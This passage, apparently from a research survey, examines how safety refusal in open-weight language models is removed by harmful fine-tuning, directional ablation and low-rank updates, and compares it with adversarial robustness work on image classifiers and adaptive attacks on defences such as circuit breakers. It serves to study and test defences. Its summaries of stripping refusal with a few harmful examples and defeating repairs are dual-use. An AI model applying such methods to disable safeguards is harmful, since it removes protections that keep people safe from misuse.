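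Differences between models also count against a single explanation. Removing one direction suppresses refusal in both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Yet the six prompt attacks that Coalson and Hong ran on the unprotected models succeeded on average 10.9 percent of the time against Llama and 47.5 percent against Gemma. Whatever makes Llama harder to attack with prompts therefore doesn't protect it against the removal of a direction.

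## Removing refusal by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes the least expertise of the ways to change a model's weights, because the attacker only has to train the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers and doesn't have to find anything inside it. Premise 3 holds here too, since models quickly stop refusing but remain useful. It is harder to tell what this shows about the dimension of refusal, because a small update can change almost any behaviour.

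### A few examples are enough

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates and 87.9 percent after six. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only ten examples, and attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests were 69 to 75 percent. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, was no more resistant.

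After those ten examples, the Llama model still solved 76 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested premise 3 more directly in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 95 harmless examples and 5 harmful ones. The model improved at the harmless task, while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from over 90 percent to 10 percent or less.

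Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, though estimates of the effect vary widely. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on three ordinary tasks, its attack success rate rose to between 3 and 23 percent, while a Gemma model's rate barely changed. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions, and measured rates of 33 to 40 percent. Both studies trained on GSM8K, after which the rate was 3.3 percent in the first and at least 34 percent in the second. They tested different models on different requests, so the typical size of the effect remains uncertain.

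### Drift and distortion

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri examined what happens to refusal directions during fine-tuning. They estimated a concept cone in the original model and took the subspace it spans, with an orthogonal basis *B₀*. They then followed the activations for harmful prompts as training went on, and re-estimated the subspace at each stage to get a new basis *B_t*. Their measure of drift is

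*drift = 1 − (sum of the singular values of B₀ᵀB_t) / k*

where *k* is the number of dimensions. For a single direction, this is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one. The table shows one comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for the RefusalGuard method, which adds a penalty to the training objective for any change to the activations inside the original subspace.

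| Measure | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations to their projection on the original subspace | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Length of that projection, relative to the start | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift of the subspace | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed how strongly harmful prompts activated each of the subspace's four directions. The directions had almost equal shares before fine-tuning, at 24 to 26 percent, but afterwards the first had 46 percent and the last only 14 percent. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri think this makes refusal more brittle, because it then relies on fewer directions.

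The drift alone doesn't show that changes in these directions cause the loss of refusal because, as with successful jailbreaks, a weak refusal signal may accompany compliance without causing it. The effect of the penalty is better evidence, since protecting the subspace preserved most refusals. After training on ten harmful examples with the penalty, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of at most 2 percent.

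But the penalty may work partly by slowing learning in general. A cosine similarity of 0.91 means 83 percent of an activation's squared length lies inside the subspace, so the subspace must carry much more than refusal. After the harmful training, the protected model solved 67 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 76 percent for the unprotected one. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri varied the number of dimensions, the layer and the strength of the penalty. Comparing the results with those for a different subspace that carries as much of the activation would show whether it matters that the protected directions are the refusal directions.

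### Restoring one direction

If fine-tuning removed refusal by suppressing one direction, putting that direction back should restore it. Lee and colleagues tried this after training models on 100 harmful examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the original refusal direction back to the activations raised refusal to at most 37 percent, compared with 92 percent in the original model. In a Qwen model, one version of the repair restored refusal to 98 percent but also made the model refuse 66 percent of plainly harmless requests.

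Replacing a layer's entire activation with the original model's worked much better. Lee and colleagues ran both models on the same text and made this replacement at every token. Refusal returned abruptly once the replaced layer was deep enough, about layer 15 of 32 in Llama. So the later layers could still produce refusals from the original activations, even though fine-tuning had changed those layers too.

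They then split the difference between the two models' activations into its largest direction and the rest, and restored each part separately. The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests that the models refused.

| Model and layer | Whole difference restored | Largest direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 of 32 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after longer, broader training, layer 26 of 32 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
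| Yi 1.5 9B, layer 40 of 48 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 13B, layer 22 of 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In OLMo 2, one direction accounted for the whole loss. In the first Llama run, neither part was enough without the other, so the loss involved at least two dimensions. The direction with the largest difference isn't necessarily the one that matters most for refusal, and a better choice might have restored more. Still, fine-tuning can remove refusal in a more complicated way even in a model where a single direction switches refusal off.

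The models could also still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged after the attack. Across six models from four families, its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.995. Most of this ability came from pretraining, since base models without safety training reached AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, only slightly below their aligned versions. The classifier's original threshold often failed after fine-tuning because the scores for harmful and harmless requests had shifted together.

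### The damage moves

The depth at which refusal returned suggests freezing every layer up to that point during fine-tuning as a defence. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate still fell to 1 percent or less, and to 4 percent or less in the other five models. When they repeated the replacement test on the Llama model, refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28, which shows that training had removed refusal through later layers instead.

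Counting explicit refusals does not fully measure the effect of this defence. Llama Guard classified 23 to 63 percent of OLMo 2 13B's replies as unsafe with the layers frozen, compared with 89 to 95 percent without freezing. Many of the other replies contained no standard refusal phrase but still described the request as illegal or unethical.

Freezing also worked against very small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama model refused at least 91 percent of harmful requests, while the unfrozen one refused at most 5 percent. Protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri used ten harmful examples to test RefusalGuard on the same Llama model, so their method might also fail with more. RefusalGuard also protects a model only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it, unlike tamper-resistant training, which prepares the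 weights before release.

Fine-tuning thus gets around premise 2 altogether. The training objective rewards harmful answers, so it favors any change to the weights that makes them more likely. If one such change is blocked, training can still make others.

### Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

Some defences assume that safety training changes the weights along directions that other training doesn't use. If so, a developer could protect safety by removing the part of a fine-tuning update that lies along those directions and keeping the rest of the update. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

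They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, and took the leading singular directions of the difference in each matrix as a candidate safety subspace. They also built candidates from models that they had trained only on safe answers. Next, they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and measured how much of each update *D* fell inside the subspace:

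*share kept = |PD|² / |D|²*

Here *P* projects onto the subspace, and *|D|²* is the sum of the squared entries of *D*. The share was about the same for useful and harmful updates, and no higher than for random subspaces of the same size. But for its size, the part of the update inside the subspace had an unusually strong effect on behaviour, improving mathematics after useful training and increasing harmfulness after harmful training.

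Filtering the fine-tuning update couldn't separate the gain in mathematics from the increase in harm. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on a mixture in which one example in five was harmful. The model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 61 to 73 percent, and its harm score rose from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they kept only the part of the update along the leading three-quarters of the alignment directions, accuracy was 68 percent and the harm score was 1.76, so both increases were a little over half as large.

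They also compared the main directions of different updates with each other. If the columns of *Q₁* and *Q₂* are orthogonal bases for two subspaces with *k₁* and *k₂* dimensions, their measure is

*overlap = |Q₁ᵀQ₂|² / min(k₁, k₂)*

The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For random subspaces of dimensions *k₁* and *k₂* in a *d*-dimensional space, its expected value is max(*k₁*, *k₂*)/*d*. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, except in the models trained only on safe answers, where the useful and safety updates did. If safety had its own subspace, one would instead expect the alignment and harmful updates to overlap most, since the first creates refusal and the second destroys it.

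Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations. They found that activations from two collections of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics problems. They concluded that safety is entangled with general learning in both weights and activations.

The conclusion about activations may not conflict with the finding that one direction controls refusal, because this overlap measure could easily miss such a direction. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 directions and differ in one have an overlap of 0.99, but the one that differs could still determine whether the model refuses. The experiment also used activations at the last generated token, whereas studies of refusal directions usually measure them before the reply begins.

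The results for weights fit better with earlier work, since Wei and colleagues also found that refusal shares many weights with ordinary tasks. An attacker who deleted the leading safety directions would probably damage the model. Fine-tuning avoids this because it adjusts shared directions instead of deleting them, and it can train useful behaviour at the same time.

### Low-rank updates can change almost anything

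Attackers often remove refusal with a low-rank update, and it is tempting to infer that refusal itself must be low-dimensional. For a weight matrix *W*, the simplest such update is

*W′ = W + abᵀ*

where *a* and *b* are vectors. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *a* and *b* together contain 8,192, or one for every 2,048 in the matrix. But the inference requires a control, namely how large an update other behaviours need.

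Researchers had measured this before the work on refusal directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the full list of a model's parameters as

*θ = θ₀ + Pz*

where *θ₀* is the pretrained model, *P* is a fixed random projection and *z* is a short list of *d* numbers. They trained only *z* and looked for the smallest *d* that reached 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters, 207 numbers were enough to learn to recognise paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer.

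Because the directions in *P* were random, the small number means that good solutions are plentiful, not that the researchers had found the place where a model handles paraphrase. A search along a few random directions succeeds only if a vast range of parameter settings would work, just as a random line in ordinary space will almost always cross a given plane but almost never another given line. A small update that removes refusal likewise suggests that there are many ways to break it, which would also be true of a widely spread mechanism.

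*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the low-rank method that most of these attacks use, tested it on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Rank-one updates to two matrices in each layer gave 73.4 percent accuracy at turning questions into database queries, compared with 73.8 percent for full fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the skill occupies a single direction in GPT-3. The paper also warns that a small rank won't suit every task, and gives learning a new language as an example.

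The inference works only if removing refusal takes a clearly smaller update than changing other behaviours. Lee and colleagues provide a rough comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using updates with a maximum rank of 16. The participation ratio of each update, computed from its squared singular values, was 3.6 to 4.0 after harmless training and 3.4 to 3.5 after harmful training, so the updates that removed refusal were barely more concentrated than ordinary ones.

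Their results also show that the harmful update was concentrated because of how training found it, and that removing refusal did not require this concentration. Removing the update's top two singular directions restored refusal to between 76 and 100 percent in four models, while removing two random directions never raised it above 26 percent. However, random directions also contain less of the update. In the Llama model, longer training reduced the repaired refusal rate to about a third of the original. An attacker who deliberately spread the update almost evenly over all 16 ranks defeated the repair completely.

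### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues explain the fragility of refusal by the shallow alignment described earlier, in which safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. Suppose that a model begins a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 replies, but continues it nine times out of ten once it has begun. Its overall rate of harmful answers is

*0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009*

Fine-tuning needs to change only the first factor. If it raises that factor to 0.9, the overall rate becomes 0.81. Training concentrates on this factor automatically, because the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. An aligned model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer and a much higher one to the continuation. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the first few tokens had the largest penalties and gradients, and that the model's predictions changed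 most there.

They then tested whether strongly constraining changes to the predictions for the first five tokens would preserve refusal. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Gemma, 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
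| Llama 2, summaries of dialogues | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2, database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |

The models still learned the harmless tasks almost as well. This is strong evidence that these models lose refusal mainly at the opening of the reply. It doesn't show that the rest of the reply stayed safe, because a model that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to produce harmful content. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune without the constraint.

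Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to the training data. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, training rarely has a harmful continuation to correct. When they added 256 artificial examples of such recoveries, the success rate of an attack that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The resulting model was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, although often less so, which suggests that shallow alignment can explain only part of the problem.

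The order of training may also affect depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with standard direct preference optimisation in three models. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer.

When refusal is shallow, a model's activations can still carry information about harm after its opening words, but the model doesn't normally use it to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless answers become easier to distinguish in the activations as an answer gets longer. The signal is clearest at inserted copies of the formatting tokens that normally introduce the model's reply, and much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself.

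### The small share of training

A simpler explanation is that safety training is only a small part of a model's training, so a little further training can outweigh it. Lee and colleagues' tests of base models are consistent with this explanation. If pretraining already teaches a model to distinguish harmful requests, safety training only has to link that distinction to refusal, and a link learned from little data may be easy to undo.

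But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation. The kind of example matters too, since just 256 recovery examples greatly improved resistance to supplied openings. None of these experiments varied the share of safety training while keeping its content the same, or compared refusal with another behaviour taught from equally little data. If other lightly trained behaviours proved just as fragile, the cause would be how models learn from small amounts of data, and spreading refusal over more directions would not by itself help it survive fine-tuning.

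## What adversarial robustness in classifiers predicts

According to premise 4, spreading safety over more dimensions makes it harder to remove. Evidence on this premise comes from image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories. In 2013, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier choose the wrong category. They call these altered pictures adversarial examples and call a classifier robust if it resists them. Researchers have since tried defending classifiers both by using fewer dimensions and by adding redundancy, but neither approach has proved reliably safer. Even in the simplest classifier, which approach is safer depends on what the attacker can change.

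### A linear classifier with 100 inputs

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses a category by the score's sign. For one picture the score is 1, so an attacker has to lower it by 1 to reach the boundary between the categories. This distance is the margin. Classifier A gives every input a weight of 0.1. Classifier B gives one input a weight of 1 and ignores the other 99. Both weight vectors have length 1.

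If the attacker can change each input by at most *ε*, the best attack pushes every input against the sign of its weight. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) gives the condition for success:

*ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀|) > margin*

The absolute weights sum to 10 in A and 1 in B. An attacker can therefore reach A's boundary by changing every input by 0.1, but must change B's single input by 1. Spreading the weights makes the classifier ten times easier to fool because 100 small changes add up.

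Other limits on the attacker give other results. The table shows the smallest change that brings the score to zero.

| Limit on the attacker | A: 100 weights of 0.1 | B: one weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any one input | 0.1 | 1 |
| Euclidean (straight-line) distance | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of all the changes | 10 | 1 |
| Number of directions projected out | 1 | 1 |

Spreading a classifier's weight across many inputs helps only against an attacker who has a limited total perturbation to divide among those inputs. It makes no difference to an attacker who can project out the weight vector.

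Langenberg and colleagues also prove that using fewer dimensions can make a linear classifier more robust. Suppose the second of two inputs is zero in every real picture, and the weights are (1, 1). The second weight doesn't affect accuracy, but it lets an attacker influence the output by changing the second input. Changing the weights to (1, 0) leaves accuracy the same and doubles the change per input that an attack needs. More generally, projecting the weights onto the subspace that contains the data never makes this attack easier, as long as the projection doesn't spread the weights more evenly over the inputs.

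### Networks with fewer dimensions

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but Langenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. Adversarial training made the weight matrices sparser and closer to low-rank. Penalties that encouraged both properties directly also improved robustness, though less than adversarial training did.

In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) instead reduced the dimension of a layer's activations, using a training penalty that pulls them, over the whole dataset, towards a low-dimensional subspace. They tested two standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. A direct attack used the low-rank network's own gradients, while a transferred attack reused changes computed on an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy in percent and the limits on the change to each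 pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Network and limit | Ordinary network, direct attack | Low-rank network, direct attack | Low-rank network, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8 | 31.0 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50, 20 | 4.5 | 76.6 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-18, 8 | 26.7 | 37.6 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-18, 20 | 2.3 | 23.6 | 25.8 |

The large apparent gain for ResNet-50 is probably due to a weak direct attack. An attacker who knows the network can also use the transferred changes, so a direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. Here the direct attack left accuracy at 76.6 percent, while the transferred attack cut it to 20.6 percent. Accuracy also hardly fell when the limit rose from 8 to 20. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists both patterns as signs of obfuscated gradients, which don't lead the search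 to adversarial examples even when they exist.

ResNet-18 showed neither sign, and its accuracy under direct attack still rose by 11 points at the smaller limit and 21 at the larger. This is better evidence that low-dimensional activations can help, although a stronger attack might have reduced these gains too.

Robustness also depends on what the method reduces. Sanyal and colleagues compared their penalty with methods that act on the weights of ResNet-50. At the smaller limit, constraining the stable rank of the weights raised accuracy from 31.0 to 37.6 percent, but pruning, which removes individual weights, lowered it to 14.5 percent.

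Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, blurred the training pictures by treating each colour channel as a matrix and keeping only its largest singular values. On ImageNet, keeping 30 singular values lowered an attack's success rate from 95.9 to 73.2 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 78.4 to 69.1 percent. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed above 99 percent even when they kept only five singular values. Adversarial training protected networks better than this method.

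These experiments are evidence that a low-dimensional mechanism can be robust, at least when attackers can make only small changes to the input. They don't show that fewer dimensions generally make a classifier safer.

### More features than dimensions

A network can represent more properties of its input, or features, than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition. It works when few features are active at once, because their directions can then overlap without interfering much. If the features had separate orthogonal directions, the network could recover the first one exactly, with weights of (1, 0, 0, …) on the features. With superposition, the weights are more like

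*(1, c, −c, c, …)*

where *c* is a small overlap.

An attacker can use these overlaps in the same way as the many small weights of classifier A. If a feature overlaps with 99 others by 0.1 each, changing every feature by at most *ε* can move that feature's reading by 10.9*ε*, compared with *ε* when nothing overlaps.

Elhage and colleagues tested this in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. They attacked the networks by adding to each input a vector at most a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other explanations are also plausible.

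Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed that the effect also runs from robustness to superposition. They trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the ordinary network had twice as much average interference between features as the robust one.

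They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of robustness, because they couldn't directly change the amount of superposition in a real image classifier. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which is indirect evidence that those networks had less superposition. In the last stage of a network, adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean ones, as one would expect if the attack worked through interference.

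In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that are easiest to disturb. In one experiment with small networks, 30 of the 100 features were strong and 70 were weak. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at two of those levels.

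The experiment's design made this result likely. At one of those two levels, the strong features give a typical input a length of nearly 10, so an attack a tenth as long is almost five times the largest value of a weak feature. The attacker could overwrite the weak features completely, so a network could hardly have preserved them. The experiment shows how robustness could reduce superposition, but real features don't divide so neatly into strong and weak.

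For refusal, this research suggests that a model is safer from small disturbances when its activation space has more room for each feature. That room depends on *d*, the size of the activation space, not on *k*, the number of dimensions that refusal occupies. This suggestion conflicts with Teo and colleagues' proposal to compress activations into a smaller space, at least if the model kept the same number of features.

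Giving features more room wouldn't protect refusal from ablation, and might even reduce the damage ablation does to other features. If a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of *c* with the refusal direction, projecting out the refusal direction shrinks that feature to *√(1 − c²)* of its length. A feature with no overlap is unchanged, and one with an overlap of 0.1 shrinks by only 0.5 percent, so a model can have a good deal of superposition and still keep its other abilities after ablation.

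### Counting the directions of attack

The search for refusal cones has a precedent in image classifiers. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for as many orthogonal changes as possible that would each make a network misclassify a handwritten digit. In a fully connected network, they found an average of 44 per image, about 25 of which also fooled a second network. In convolutional networks, they found an average of 15 per image, 2 of which also fooled a second network.

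These numbers don't mean that the networks recognised digits through 44 separate mechanisms. Tramèr and colleagues prove a result about the gradient of the network's error. Suppose that a direction is good enough for the attacker if it has at least a share *α* of the gradient's effect. The largest number of orthogonal directions that meet this condition is

*1/α²*, rounded down, or the dimension of the space if that is smaller

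With *α* = 0.15, the result is 44. A perfectly linear classifier, which relies on one direction, would also have 44 orthogonal directions of attack if the attacker could make changes about seven times as large as the best direction requires. The calculation in an earlier section, in which one controlling direction produced a whole cone, uses the same arithmetic. A high count mostly shows that the attacker can make much larger changes than the best direction requires, which is bad for the defender.

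Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attack based on the difference in means, which uses no information about the classifier. They computed the difference between the average pictures of a 3 and a 7, and shifted each digit along it towards the other category. Accuracy fell from 98 to 39 percent in a linear classifier and from 99 to 43 percent in a fully connected network, but only from nearly 100 to 76 percent in a convolutional one. The attack can therefore work against nonlinear networks, but it is less effective when the network transforms its input in more complicated ways.

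The classifier research most favourable to premise 4 concerns universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many pictures. Langenberg and colleagues describe earlier work that partly explains them by the network's gradients. If the shortest routes across the decision boundary from different pictures lie in a shared low-dimensional space, one change can work for all of them. Directional ablation is universal in a similar sense, because it removes the same direction on every prompt. That is why removing one direction failed against the invented mechanism with three redundant detectors, which different prompts activated in different proportions.

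### Combining several classifiers

Redundancy has a simple advantage in theory. Suppose that *N* detectors read orthogonal directions, and that each is above its threshold by 1. If any single detector can trigger refusal, an attacker has to lower all *N* of them, which takes a Euclidean distance of

*√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N*

Four detectors thus double the distance, and 100 make it ten times as large. If all the detectors have to agree, the distance stays at 1.

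Tramèr and colleagues made two classifiers rely on different evidence by altering images of 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, but a quadratic one can, because the sign of the two pixels' product reveals the digit. Attacks on one classifier then no longer fooled the other. To fool both, an attacker had to combine the changes that fooled each one, so redundancy made the attack harder but didn't prevent it.

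Classifiers built from several networks have done much worse than the theory allows. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined three such defences on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that learn different yes-or-no tasks, combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
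| Networks trained to make different mistakes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The attacks in the first two rows used the same limits as the original papers. The third used a smaller limit than the original, which makes the low accuracy more striking.

One likely reason is that the networks weren't independent. In the 2017 experiments, two networks' decision boundaries were usually closer to each other than to the picture, so a change that moved a picture across one boundary often moved it across the other. Networks trained on the same task with the same pictures tend to rely on similar features. Several refusal directions trained on the same harmful prompts could have the same weakness.

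These failures don't refute premise 4. The 2020 paper explicitly leaves open whether some version of the techniques could improve robustness. But its results show that having several components, even ones trained to differ, is poor evidence of redundancy.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

The original papers overestimated these defences because their attacks were too weak. For example, the set of networks trained to make different mistakes kept nearly half its accuracy mainly because the researchers stopped the attack's search too early. Researchers can avoid such errors only by using knowledge of the defence to design the attack, which is called an adaptive attack.

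Athalye and colleagues had already found the same problem in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. The seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some used operations without a useful gradient, some added randomness, and others made the computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. One of the two remaining defences, a form of adversarial training, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

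By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but these were often inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 of these defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. One, ME-Net, deleted random pixels and rebuilt the picture with low-rank methods. Its accuracy under attack fell from 35 to 15 percent once the attack accounted for the randomness. No single strategy worked against all 13 defences, so a fixed set of standard attacks can't replace an analysis of how each defence works.

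A defence can also pass the usual checks and still be weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the absence of the known warning signs as proof that gradients aren't obfuscated. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the signs don't cover every case.

Work on language models has repeated much of this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks and found success rates above 90 percent for most, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys four defences that clean up inputs to text and multimodal models with diffusion-style processes. None had been tested against an attacker who computes gradients through the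 whole defence. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) applies defence-aware testing to training meant to make models resist harmful fine-tuning, and its tests include three small language models. Researchers have also tested representation rerouting, which pushes the activations behind harmful output away from their original direction, against stronger attacks than those in its first tests.

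A proof can give a guarantee that testing can't, but usually for a narrower claim. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a filter against injected instructions with a formal guarantee that such instructions can't authorise an action. All 12 attempts to authorise an action in the adaptive tests failed, but that alone would be weak evidence, so confidence in this protection comes mainly from the proof. There is no comparable proof that a language model will recognise a harmful request.

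These lessons also apply to defences that spread or hide refusal, so researchers need to test those defences by searching for new directions in the defended model.

### Limits that don't apply to language models

Research on image classifiers assumes that the attacker can make only small changes. Without this limit, the problem makes little sense, because the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of a truck. Athalye and colleagues check whether an attack works properly by raising the limit, since any classifier should fail completely when the allowed change is large enough.

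Someone who writes prompts can depart far from the original wording, for example by putting a request inside a long story or translating it, as long as the model still gives the answer they want. But they have to work with text, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the search over separate tokens as a central difficulty for text attacks, because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't change by a tiny amount. A language model can therefore look robust because the search is hard, even if a successful prompt exists. This resembles obfuscated gradients, except that the difficulty comes from language and is present even without a defence.

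The criteria for success also differ. An image attack succeeds when the classifier chooses the wrong category. An attacker who wants harmful help needs the model to comply and to answer competently, so it matters that some prompt attacks make the model less capable.

Someone with open weights is not bound by the limit on distance or the restriction to text. Their main constraint is that the model should remain useful after the change. In the linear example, projecting out the classifier's one direction disabled it regardless of the number of inputs or the size of the margin. Training could likewise double the distance between harmful prompts and the point at which a model stops refusing. This might help against small disturbances, but not against directional ablation, which works however strong the refusal signal is.

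## Representation rerouting and the attacks that followed

Directional ablation stops a model from refusing, so it can give harmful answers it would otherwise withhold. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, is a defence that targets the harmful answer itself. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to redirect their activations when they begin to produce harmful text, which often turns the reply into gibberish. The defence did very well in its first tests and much worse in later ones, though it has withstood some fixed edits that succeed against simpler mechanisms.

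### The case for targeting harmful output

Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training leaves the internal states that produce harmful text intact and only makes them harder to reach, so an attack that gets past refusal faces no further defense. Adversarial training blocks particular attacks, but a new attack can reach the same states another way. The outputs that developers want to prevent are easier to define than the endless prompts an attacker might write. If a harmful output depends on the same activations whichever attack led to it, disrupting those activations should also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet.

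Rerouting can also take effect at any token, because a language model computes new activations for each one. An attacker therefore has to keep control throughout the reply, rather than succeed once per picture as with an image classifier. This means rerouting can still work after the model has written a compliant opening, which is where the shallow alignment described by Qi and colleagues fails.

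Representation rerouting doesn't depend on the refusal direction. A rerouted model with that direction removed should start to comply and then break down. This prediction relies on the assumption that harmful text produces recognisable activations however the model came to write it.

### How the training works

Representation rerouting uses two copies of a model, one frozen and one with trainable low-rank updates. Training uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful material, and the second contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound sensitive and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals.

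At each step, both copies read the same harmful text. Let *a* be the frozen copy's activation at some layer and token, and *b* the trained copy's. The rerouting loss is

*L_s = max(0, a·b / (|a||b|))*

The loss is the cosine similarity of the two activations, with negative values counted as zero. If *a* is (1, 0), the loss is 0.6 for *b* = (0.6, 0.8) and zero for both *b* = (0, 1) and *b* = (−0.6, 0.8). Training turns the harmful activation only until it is perpendicular to its original direction, because turning it further would not reduce the loss.

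Both copies also read the same harmless text, and the retention loss is the distance between their activations:

*L_r = |a − b|*

This term keeps the model's ordinary computation in place. With *t* for the current step, *T* for the total number of steps and *α* for a constant, training minimises

*L = α(1 − t/2T)L_s + α(t/2T)L_r*

Training starts with nearly all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on the two loss terms. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

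A model that refuses reliably seldom enters the states that representation rerouting is meant to disrupt. To produce these states in Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues added harmful answers without their requests to the training data. This reduced the average attack success rate from 5.8 to 2.5 percent. Leaving refusals out of the retention data reduced it further, to 0.6 percent, but made the model less capable.

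### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of the ten tests, followed by two measures of general ability.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
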